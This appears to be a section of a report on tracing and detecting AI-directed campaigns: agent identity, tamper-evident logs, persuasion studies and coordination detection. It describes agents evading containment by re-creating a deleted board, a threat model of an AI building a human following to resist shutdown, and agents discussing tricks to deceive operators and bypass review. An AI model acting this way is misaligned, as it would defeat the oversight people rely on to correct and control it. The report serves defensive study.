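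The administrator had clearly noticed something and was trying to stop it, but could not keep up by removing pages by hand. The posts continued until 22 June and then almost ceased. The researchers believe OpenAI intervened, because internet addresses that they link to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. The timing makes their explanation likely, though they could see only what the agents had written on the wiki, not OpenAI's internal records or the agents' private reasoning.

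OpenAI had a similar problem on its own systems. Its researchers told a conference in August that agents involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face had turned an internal software store into a message board. The company deleted the board, cancelled the agents' stolen or shared credentials and rebuilt the system. According to Scientific American, the agents then re-created the board by another method and resumed work. Von Arx and her colleagues think these agents were a different group from those on the wiki.

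Very little of this activity was aimed at people. The wiki case is relevant because estimates of how likely a plot is to leak rest on the assumption that an AI planner wouldn't have to coordinate where outsiders might see it. These agents coordinated in public, in plain language, and left a record that anyone could read. But an obscure page can go unread for a long time even when it is public, and outsiders took more than three months to publish this record.

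### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table counts from the first known act in each case. Two cases have more than one row because different people noticed different things.

| Case | Who noticed | Sign | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack article, February | The programmer it attacked | A public article with his name in it | Soon after publication |
| German wiki, from 24 May | The wiki's administrator | Unwanted pages | 26 days or less |
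| German wiki | OpenAI, apparently | Not public | About 28 days |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | The wiki's edit history | 103 days, to publication |
| False police tip, 18 July | Anthropic | Its own investigation | 72 days |
| myNetwork attack, 25–28 July | Demir | Malware in the proposed code | Less than 35 hours |
| myNetwork attack | AISI | Traffic through Tor | About three days at most |
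| Medicare portal intrusion | – | – | 84 days until Australia was informed |

The last row measures something different from the others. It shows that Australia learned of the intrusion into a portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, after 84 days, but not when the company responsible first noticed. The Philadelphia case shows why this matters. The police learned of the tip after 81 days, and for 72 of those days Anthropic didn't know about it either. Faster disclosure could have saved nine days at most. Only reading the agent's records sooner could have shortened the rest of the delay.

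The quickest discoveries came from people who were looking at what the agent was trying to change, or who were its target. Demir was reading the code, and Shambaugh could hardly overlook an article about himself. The slowest came from organisations reviewing records of actions that had caused no trouble at the time. The cases are few and uneven, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent has to show something to anyone it wants to persuade, while a form that lands in a spam folder gives nobody a reason to investigate.

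An AI-directed campaign would contain both kinds of act. In the port case, the employee had something to notice, but the official didn't. If somebody found the slanted assessment only by rereading old records, after a delay like Philadelphia's, the bidding could easily be over.

As with the American spies, these are only the cases that somebody found, so typical delays may be longer. AISI has been searching its earlier tests for behaviour it might have missed, and by the time of its report it had scanned around 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages. It can do this because it keeps its transcripts, but a small firm that runs an agent on a cheap server may have none to search.

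Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had grouped together incidents with quite different technical causes. OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected their agents to the internet, and AISI had connected its agents deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said.

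Organisations have since tightened their controls. AISI is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on 9 October the Trump administration said AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents. Official guidance on handling the incidents followed. A duty to notify would not have helped Demir, because he had to decide whether to trust Lena Brandt before the only organisation that could have told him who she was had read its agent's messages.

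## Tracing human acts to AI instructions: agent identity and logs

Demir could have settled his doubts in a minute if GitHub had shown him that Lena Brandt was an AI agent running on a British government computer. Standards bodies and companies are designing systems that could provide this information. An agent identity is a verifiable identifier that ties an AI agent's actions to the agent and to whoever launched it. A delegation chain is the record of who authorised whom, from a person through one or more agents to an action. With both and a good log, an investigator might be able to trace a person's action back to the AI system that prompted it.

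### From the leaked prices back to the adviser

If Bidder B in the port case finds out which employee sold its draft prices, the police then have to trace the sale from him to the port authority's AI adviser. They need a record of every step to do that.

| Step | Record the police need | Who holds it | How long the holder must keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee sends the prices | Log of the file and the outgoing email | Bidder B | Bidder B decides |
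| The message that prompted him | The consultancy's emails | The employee and both email providers | Depends on the country and provider |
| The account behind the message | Sign-up details, login addresses, payments | Email provider and bank | Varies for email; usually at least five years for bank records |
| The agent using the account | An identifier tied to each login | Whoever issued the identifier | No general rule |
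| The delegation chain | Who authorised the agent, and to do what | The port authority and the services the agent used | No general rule |
| The model's log | Prompts, replies and actions | The port authority or its AI supplier | At least six months if the EU's AI Act applies; otherwise mostly a matter of contract |

The police could probably trace the account by ordinary methods, though they would have to act quickly. American law, for example, lets the authorities order an email provider to preserve records for 90 days. The order can be renewed, but it covers only records the provider still has when it arrives.

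Investigators are most likely to lose the trail when they try to identify the agent. The email provider may know the name, phone number and internet addresses connected with the account, but not whether a person or a program was using it. Even AI developers may know little about their users. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports.

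Public services have similar gaps. In November 2026 Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, assessed what existing systems can establish before a government service lets an agent act. According to Biometric Update's *World Bank, ITU*, she rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at showing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A way to confirm that an agent is authorized to take a particular action was still "to be built."

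### Giving an agent an identity

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), partly because it may be unclear whom to investigate after an incident. Each identifier would belong to a single instance of a system, such as one chat session, which they compared to identifying a particular Boeing 747. People dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up facts about it, such as its safety certificates. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and another group of colleagues, describes the wider set of tools this would need, including ways to bind an agent to a person or company that is responsible for it.

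Tobin South and colleagues worked out one way to do the binding in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), using login systems that websites already have. A service would receive three digitally signed tokens: one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and one stating what the user has allowed the agent to do. If the port adviser tried to open an email account, the provider could see that it was an agent, that it worked for the port authority and that nobody had authorised it to set up a consultancy. South's later white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, includes use cases where agents delegate to other agents and where they work for several users at once, as the port adviser does.

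It matters whether the identifier belongs to the software or to one running copy of it. The digital identity specialist Heather Flanagan (2026) notes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers haven't always been precise about this. Suppose the police learn that the consultancy's emails came from the same model as the port adviser. If a million other customers use that model, the police have learned very little. They need to know whether the adviser's copy launched the copy that wrote the emails.

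*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as the digital signature of its current code and model. Systems would check that identity again at every critical operation. This should expose an agent that somebody has tampered with, but a misaligned AI adviser would pass because its code and model are exactly what the port authority bought.

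### NIST's ten tenets

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes widely used technical guidance, started a project on these problems in February 2026. In its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked basic questions, such as how an organisation should identify its agents and what information about them is essential. It received more than 600 responses.

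On 27 October, NIST published ten tenets for agent identity systems in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Harold Booth and three co-authors (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should be involved when the stakes rise. The organisation should keep an agent's permissions separate from the agent's decisions about what to try. It should also record the agent's actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent can't alter.

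The project's title now refers to "SI agents". Under an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI. The new term covers ordinary office agents, so it doesn't imply that an agent is more capable than people.

Most of these tenets apply regardless of an agent's motive. If the port authority had followed them, the adviser might have decided to buy Bidder B's prices but lacked permission to email strangers or spend money. But the tenets are voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. They would also give the port authority no control over a copy of the adviser running on a rented server.

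### The proposal before the IETF

An agent's actions often cross several organisations, each with its own logs. Mirja Kühlewind, an engineer at Ericsson, wants the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, to make these logs compatible. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, May 2026) argues that existing systems each capture part of what happened but give no common way to establish who initiated an action, under what authority, and how the permissions changed along the way.

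The IETF declined her request for a session in July but held one at its November meeting in San Francisco. The session was a preliminary discussion of whether and how to set up a working group, and the rules on the IETF agenda excluded presentations of proposed solutions. A common standard therefore seems some way off.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe what the records might look like. Theirs is an individual draft, which has no formal standing as a standard. It proposes four kinds of record:

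- Interaction records cover what a person asked for or approved, and what the agent replied.
- Action records cover what the agent then did, such as calling another service.
- Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, with any limits on it.
- Authorization transition records show when permissions changed and who changed them.

Each record has a number that identifies the whole task and a pointer to the event that led to it. In the draft's example, user-123 asks agent-42 to do something, agent-42 creates a calendar entry, and the record of that action names both in order. If agent-42 then lets another agent send emails, a new record adds that agent to the chain, and nobody may remove or reorder the earlier names. The calendar service also records the request it received, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on agent-42's account of it.

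An auditor could use these records to look for actions that no person had asked for. The port authority asked its adviser to compare bids, but nobody asked it to pay an employee of Bidder B. This check could be very useful, but the adviser might cite the original request as its reason for every action. The auditor would then have to decide whether buying a competitor's prices was part of comparing the bids.

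Every service along the way also has to preserve the chain. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the proposal on a mailing list, asked for guidance on what happens when one step uses a different kind of login, such as a browser cookie. One old system in the middle could break the chain and leave the police unable to connect the two halves.

### Making a log hard to rewrite

A log is weak evidence if the suspect can edit it. Engineers can reduce this problem with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint.

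In a hash chain, the computer calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. If *H* is the hash function, then *h*₁ = *H*(entry 1), *h*₂ = *H*(entry 2, *h*₁) and *h*₃ = *H*(entry 3, *h*₂). The table shows three entries from the port adviser's log. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones, which often have 64 characters.

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone rewrites entry 2 |
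|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 Official asks for a comparison of the bids | 7c1 | 7c1 |
| 2 | 09:14 Adviser raises Bidder B's expected crane downtime from 3% to 8% | b40 | 2d8 |
| 3 | 09:20 Adviser sends its assessment to the official | e95 | a17 |

Suppose somebody changes the 8% in entry 2 back to 3%. The text no longer matches b40. If they replace b40 with 2d8, entry 3 no longer matches e95, because e95 was calculated using b40. They could then replace e95 with a17, and the log would look consistent again.

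He would be caught only if somebody else had kept a copy of e95. The same is true if he deletes entry 3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. So the protection depends on sending fingerprints to someone outside his control. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial system that sends them to outside witnesses. The witnesses can detect a rewritten or shortened history even if the operator controls the log and its signing key.

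Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend using several independent registers when one might be compromised. They would also let a record carry evidence about the computer that produced it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, the Linux Foundation now oversees TRACE, a specification that uses special hardware to provide evidence of what software ran and which policies applied.

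These methods protect an entry once it is written, but they can't ensure that it is true. If the adviser gives "recent maintenance reports" as its reason for the 8%, and no such reports exist, the chain will preserve the lie. The chain also won't show a gap where the adviser did something and never logged it.

### How long the log has to last

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest legal duty to keep AI logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

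These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring and policing. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Even then, the Act's logging rules might not cover the port adviser, because its list of high-risk uses doesn't obviously include comparing bids for a lease. The system that runs the cranes could well be covered as a safety component. The authority might therefore have to keep logs for the crane system but not for the advice that determined who controlled the cranes.

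Six months is also short for a serious investigation. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip in Philadelphia, so six months would have been enough in that case. But Polish investigators worked for a year before the government blamed Russia for the Warsaw shopping centre fire, and Bidder B might not become suspicious until the new operator had been running the terminal for several years.

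Data protection law gives organisations a reason to delete logs sooner. EU law generally lets them keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as they need it for their purpose. A careful port authority could therefore delete the adviser's conversations as soon as the minimum retention period ended. A court or regulator can usually order the authority to keep them, but only after somebody has noticed a problem.

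### Agents that look like people

Good records can point to the wrong person if an agent uses someone's login. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that people were commonly giving agents their own passwords. Others ran agents from their own user accounts, so the agents' commands appeared to come from them. Many agents use an API key, a code that gives a program access to a service, but the key doesn't identify who is using it.

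In an example from a webinar by Indicio, which sells digital credentials, Sarah gives her household's AI assistant her frequent-flyer login so it can watch for cheap fares. One night it spends 120,000 of her miles without permission. According to Biometric Update's *Indicio*, the airline can't tell whether Sarah, her husband, the assistant or a thief made the booking. The company also cited a survey in which 68% of IT and security professionals couldn't tell an AI's actions from a person's.

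The port official would have a worse problem if the adviser used her account to email the consultancy, because the log would list her as the sender. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes a warning from six national cyber agencies about a similar case, in which an agent acts under a trusted identity and the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection." American courts haven't settled the legal position either. Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don't* (2026) cites Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent as a sign that it is unclear whether the user or the agent is accessing a system.

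One possible fix is to ask for proof that a human approved each important action. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face-scanning software, told a conference that a password or passkey can't show whether a human or an agent approved an action. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* describes iProov's approach, which includes a scan of a live face.

A face scan would protect the official from an adviser that used her account. It would do little against proxies, because they are human. The consultancy's director already rents out his passport for $300 a month and would probably agree to scan his face for a little more money. The official would also pass the scan when she signed the slanted assessment. If the system asked her to approve every small step, she might stop reading the requests, which NIST calls consent fatigue.

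### Models that nobody is logging

Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that determine how it works. The person running it can switch off logging and give it no identifier. The developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Online services could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but an agent could then claim to be human. NIST admits that businesses may struggle to tell agents from humans when customers use their own agents. To enforce this refusal strictly, a service would have to make every human customer prove they were human. So agent identifiers will probably work best for agents whose operators want to follow the rules.

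This matters less if the campaign starts inside a monitored organisation. The port adviser would first need to rent a server or start a copy of a model elsewhere, and the authority's network might record that step. The police would then have a lead even if the outside copy had kept no log. They would not have that lead if the system had run privately from the beginning.

### Advice that travels by voice

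A digital trail can end when someone passes on an AI's advice in conversation. Suppose the official reads the adviser's assessment and mentions over lunch that Bidder B's cranes break down a lot. A colleague on the evaluation committee remembers this the next week and gives Bidder B a low score. The colleague's computer contains no message from the adviser. If the police ask why he marked Bidder B down, he may say that everybody knew about the cranes.

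The police would have to interview people to work out where the claim started. They could do this for one tender, but it would be slow, and some of the witnesses would misremember. An AI system wouldn't need to plan for the claim to spread from person to person, since people repeat useful advice anyway.

In the official's case, by contrast, every record could be intact. She knows that the adviser wrote the assessment, her signature is on it, and the authority has the log. But nobody has a reason to examine the log, because it contains an office tool's answer to a question about cranes. Even a careful reader might accept 8% downtime as a cautious estimate.

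According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, NIST's concept paper excluded systems that consist only of a language model and don't use tools to take action. That makes sense for a project about access rights, but a model that only writes reports can still influence a thirty-year lease. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design doesn't ensure that the model behind the agent is aligned. It also doesn't address a service that refuses to keep records, or operators who all collude.

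### What a complete log would prove

Even a complete log would mainly prove that the adviser gave certain advice and the official received it. Investigators would still need to show that the advice caused her decision, since she might have preferred Bidder A anyway.

An experiment could help estimate how likely it is that the adviser's assessment changed an official's preference. For example, suppose 100 officials score the bids without the assessment and 60 prefer Bidder A, while 90 of another 100 similar officials prefer Bidder A after reading it. About 60 of the second group would presumably have preferred Bidder A anyway, so the assessment led at least 30 of the 90 to switch to Bidder A. It could have led as many as 40 to switch, if it also led 10 away from Bidder A. The chance that it made the difference for any one official who read it and preferred Bidder A is therefore between 33%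 and 44%.

A court that had to be more than 50% sure couldn't find that the advice changed this official's decision, even though the adviser would have moved at least 30 in every 100 decisions towards Bidder A. Investigators may therefore find it easier to prove an AI system's influence across many decisions than in the single decision that led to the complaint. Notes the official made before reading the assessment would be better evidence about her own case.

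Proving that the advice caused the decision wouldn't show that the adviser sought the lease for its own ends. The adviser could have made a mistake, a corrupt manager could have told it to favour Bidder A, or somebody could have hidden instructions in one of the bid documents. Good interaction records would help investigators check for such instructions, and might clear Bidder A's managers, who never gave any.

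To test whether the adviser has an aim, investigators could run it again on altered bids. Bidder A's real plan puts the terminal under the AI system's control. Investigators could move that feature to Bidder B's plan and change nothing else. If the adviser then started marking down Bidder A, it would seem to favour AI control rather than a particular company. That would be decent evidence, but the adviser might honestly overrate automated ports. It might also recognise the test and give a fair answer.

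The investigators would need the same version of the model, with the same settings and documents. The supplier may have replaced that version by then, and a log kept for six months is less useful if nobody has kept the model that produced it.

### What traceability would reveal about everyone else

Records that let the police follow an AI-directed campaign would also let companies and governments follow ordinary people. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits her medical condition, fits her budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. That request would tell an airline much more about her than her browsing alone would. Flanagan worries most about identifiers that would let different services combine their data about a person.

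Kühlewind and Birkholz would limit this risk by letting a public register hold only the fingerprint of a conversation, while the text stayed elsewhere. An agent could use a different identifier with each service, and a log could encrypt the chain so only a particular auditor could read it. But a registered fingerprint still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. Separate identifiers would also make it harder for the police to discover that the consultancy and the residents' volunteer were the same agent, unless a court could order someone to reveal the connection.

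The case for full records is strongest when an agent works for a public body or a large company, especially if it can spend money, hire people or change access rights. The port authority has no privacy of its own to protect, though its staff do. The records might also be the best defence Bidder A's managers and the official have against a false accusation. The case is much weaker when someone uses an agent at home to find a doctor or complain about her landlord.

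Flanagan points out that a service can identify software as an agent without identifying the person who uses it. That distinction would help the residents near the port, who would want to know that the helpful volunteer was a program but wouldn't want the council to know which of them had asked an AI to improve a letter about lorry fumes. A label on the volunteer's emails could have identified it as a program.

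## Detecting an AI-organised movement of real believers

Even if a label had told the residents that their volunteer was a program, most of them would presumably have kept objecting to the road because of the lorry fumes. They are persuaded proxies, and an investigator looking for bribes, threats or forged orders would find none in their case. An AI system might organise a whole movement of such people. To detect it, somebody would have to distinguish its followers from people who simply hold the same opinion.

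### The memetic cocoon

The "memetic cocoon" argument gives a reason why an AI system might want a movement. It assumes a system that is good at changing people's minds but couldn't take over factories or power stations without a serious risk that somebody would notice and shut it down. The system runs in a few large data centres and can't easily copy itself elsewhere, so the people who could switch it off are its main problem. Talking to them takes fewer resources than building robots and looks much less like an attack. The system therefore builds public support first, and seeks physical power only once shutting it down would be very damaging politically.

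An AI seeking power would need a broad following. If it won over only a few executives, their colleagues might object and a government could still intervene, and if it built only a small cult, everyone else could dismiss it. To attract different kinds of people, it would need several messages at once, perhaps a faith for some, a plan for economic renewal for others, and for cynics the claim that it will win anyway. It would also give members real benefits, such as work and companionship. The AI's owner might tolerate all this because devoted users are good for business.

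The argument depends on the AI staying at this middle level of ability for years. If it could soon seize power directly, it would have little reason to use slow persuasion. The argument is also stronger if only a few such systems exist, because if there were many, at least one would probably try something faster. The plan would have to survive retraining and the arrival of newer models.

Nobody has found an AI system carrying out such a plan. But there is some evidence on whether AI can persuade people, whether users will spread its ideas, and whether they will defend a model that its developer wants to retire.

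### How far one conversation moves people

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

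| Persuaders | Number | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

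The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also very bad at telling when their partner had made things up.

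In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21p relative to the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by 7p. So the AI's advantage extended to behaviour, although giving away part of a small bonus takes much less commitment than joining a movement.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their policy views five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The follow-up wasn't in their preregistered plan, but it is the most useful result here. A campaign could use a brief shift in opinion to win a vote next week,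 but it couldn't rely on one to make people defend an AI system for years.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and an organiser wouldn't stop after one conversation. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain these effects or add to them. The participants were also paid to talk to a stranger, so their responses are weak evidence of how someone would respond to a chatbot they had confided in every evening for a year.

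### Personas that users passed on

Some people with that kind of relationship have spread their chatbot's ideas. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes users who believed they had "awakened" a persona, which is a character, often with its own name, that a language model plays in conversation. Most of these personas were in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts, and possibly thousands, by hand.

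The typical user began posting long manifestos written by the persona, much of them about spirals and self-awareness. Some users campaigned for AI rights or set up forums where they pasted in messages so that two personas could talk. Many shared "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on a newer model, GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. Users also made "spores", files for restoring a particular persona later or on another company's model.

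CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that personas began to organise projects of this kind in about 30% of cases. One user commented, "We are being used as copy and paste bots." The 30% rate is high given the work involved, but people who post about their chatbot are probably keener than those who don't.

People with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, which is the strongest evidence that the models were steering events. Some were upset that strangers had published what they took to be their own insights, which suggests to Lopez that the themes often arose independently. Two personas switched to base64, a standard encoding that few people can read at sight but anyone can decode with a free tool. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, commitments to non-violence.

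But users of the same model can get matching ideas without any plan. If a thousand people ask one chatbot to name a lighthouse keeper, many will probably get the same name. Lopez noticed that the cases rose sharply soon after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March 2025. An update that reaches everyone at once is a good explanation for unconnected people starting at about the same time. Users also copied seeds from one another. The few personas that opposed the spiral ideas seemed to be agreeing with users who opposed those ideas.

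Lopez considers whether the pattern was a deliberate takeover attempt but thinks it more likely that it mostly emerged without one. The comparison with parasites doesn't require intent, since parasites such as tapeworms don't plan. One commenter on the post objected that the users might simply be altruists, because someone who sincerely believed that a suffering mind was trapped in their computer would fairly naturally post odd texts on its behalf. Lopez replied that the personas also flattered people's sense of their own importance, and that a relationship can be parasitic even when the host is willing.

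*Persona Parasitology*, a later post, points out that the discussion had mostly used the parasite idea to describe cases, and asks what the idea would predict. Predictions would help investigators too. Almost any theory can explain a manifesto after it is posted, so a theory of hidden direction should predict what a persona will ask its users to do next.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. This is the closest real event to the memetic cocoon, because people who liked an AI system publicly resisted its removal and delayed it by about six months.

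Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first wave of protest. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others saw it as a unique companion. Lai found that losing their choice of model helped turn their private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. About 23,000 of the posts gave a clear reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the way GPT-4o wrote, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement, with some posts counted under two headings. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, so the exact shares may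 be inaccurate.

The evidence in these studies mostly points to ordinary attachment rather than direction by the model. Posting surged when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, when it announced the model's retirement and when it retired the model, as one would expect from customers reacting to news. Complaining about short notice or a worse replacement is also reasonable. But public posts can't show what GPT-4o had said in private. A user might have asked it to draft a protest, or it might have brought up its own retirement and suggested one, and the resulting posts on X could look identical.

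A model might gain protection from retirement without trying to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. Training that rewards whatever users like could have this effect. Lopez adds that future models will know the tactic works, presumably because their training data will describe it.

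OpenAI still retired the model in the end, when protest was at its peak, and 6,270 accounts is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. An AI that relied on its followers to prevent its shutdown would need much broader support than GPT-4o had.

### What agents say about managing people

One might hope to find AI agents discussing such a movement on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) studied about 1.1 million posts and a similar number of comments from 103,408 agents. They used a language model to find and classify sentences that generalised about people. Of 5,248 judgments about people's morality, friendliness, competence or autonomy, just over half were criticisms of their competence.

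They also searched by keyword for hostile posts and found a small set, some of which discussed handling human operators. One agent claimed that it ran its computer's fan at full speed whenever its owner walked in, so that he would think it was working hard on his project. Others offered tricks such as pausing before an answer to make it seem more thoughtful. More seriously, some posts described human review as a weak checkpoint and argued for systems that could survive without it.

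This is weak evidence. A keyword search for hostility can't measure how common it is, and there is no evidence that the agent with the noisy fan did what it claimed. The post reads like a joke, and a person may have written it, because a security flaw in Moltbook's early days let people post as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to establish who was behind six of the site's most famous episodes, including an invented religion and manifestos against humanity. None of the six clearly began with an agent acting on its own. Four showed signs of human involvement, one resulted from the platform's design, and the evidence on the last was mixed. Anyone who took the manifestos as proof of an AI-organised movement was probably reading posts by people pretending to be AIs.

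### How platforms find coordination

Social media companies look for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", in which groups of accounts work together while misleading others about who they are. The companies combine several signals because any single one can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | How it can expose a false network | What sincere followers might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Shared links | Accounts repeatedly post the same obscure pages | Members share a petition |
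| Timing | Accounts post within seconds of each other, or on a fixed schedule | Members react to the same news |
| Text similarity | Accounts use the same sentences with small changes | Members repeat a slogan, or each gets fresh wording from a chatbot |
| Account networks | Accounts share devices, payment details or creation dates | Members have their own phones and long histories |

Li's study used the timing of posts to judge whether a person was prompting a Moltbook agent. Many agents wake at regular intervals, so Li measured how much the gaps between an agent's posts varied by dividing their standard deviation by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have an average of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.7 hours, which gives a score of 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but give a score of 1.16. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was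 running by itself, and scores above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it.

By this measure, about 15% of the agents with enough posts to classify ran by themselves and 55% had human influence. A 44-hour shutdown of the site let Li check the measure, because agents needed a person to log them in again afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. Li also found four accounts that had produced 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to within a second. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

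That is a success against crude automation, though an AI system could easily add random delays. Such detection would do much less against a movement of believers. The 2016 rallies were backed by fake accounts that a platform could find, but this movement's members would be who they said they were. They would post from their own phones, after work, in words they agreed with. If the AI gave its advice in private chats, the members might never contact one another, leaving no network of accounts to map.

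The same signals could also flag people who had done nothing wrong. The #keep4o accounts used one hashtag, posted in bursts and made similar demands. A detector that looked only for coordination would have flagged these accounts, even though they belonged to thousands of annoyed customers.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes defences against large groups of AI-run accounts that imitate people. Platforms would look for statistically unlikely coordination, with audits that outsiders can follow, and test their defences against simulated swarms. The paper also suggests ways for users to prove they are human without giving up privacy, less advertising money for fake engagement, and an "AI Influence Observatory" where researchers and other groups would share evidence.

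These proposals would help if an AI system used fake members to make its movement look bigger or to draw in the first real ones. Once real people had joined, proof of humanity would favour the movement, because every sincere member would pass. The observatory might still help by comparing reports from several platforms and countries, but it would need evidence of what the chatbots had been saying.

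### What might give an AI organiser away

The most promising sign would be one model giving unconnected people matching, specific advice that they hadn't asked for. Suppose 400 people in different towns ask a chatbot about asthma, job applications or a noisy neighbour, and it steers all of them towards the same little-known petition for more automated ports. That would be much harder to explain than if 400 people asked for help with a speech and all got the same one.

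Even then, investigators would have to rule out ordinary causes. The petition might be in the news, so a chatbot that searches the web would keep finding it. The developer might have instructed the model to recommend it, or an outsider might have planted instructions on a popular page. Investigators could check by putting the same questions to other models with the same web access. If those models never mentioned the petition, investigators could test older versions of the suspect model to find out when the advice began.

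They would also want to know whose interests the advice served. Testers could pose as supporters of two equally reasonable campaigns, one of which would give AI systems more power, much as investigators could give the port adviser altered bids. If the model offered one side a plan and a list of contacts, and the other side only encouragement, that would be decent evidence of a bias. It wouldn't prove that the model had a plan of its own, because models can pick up biases from their training data.

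Investigators could also look at the order of events. In most movements, somebody makes a public call and people respond. If members began taking the same unusual step before anyone had publicly suggested it, investigators could ask them where they got the idea. Sincere members have no obvious reason to lie about this, and many might willingly name their chatbot. But advice also spreads by conversation, so members who heard it secondhand may name a friend instead.

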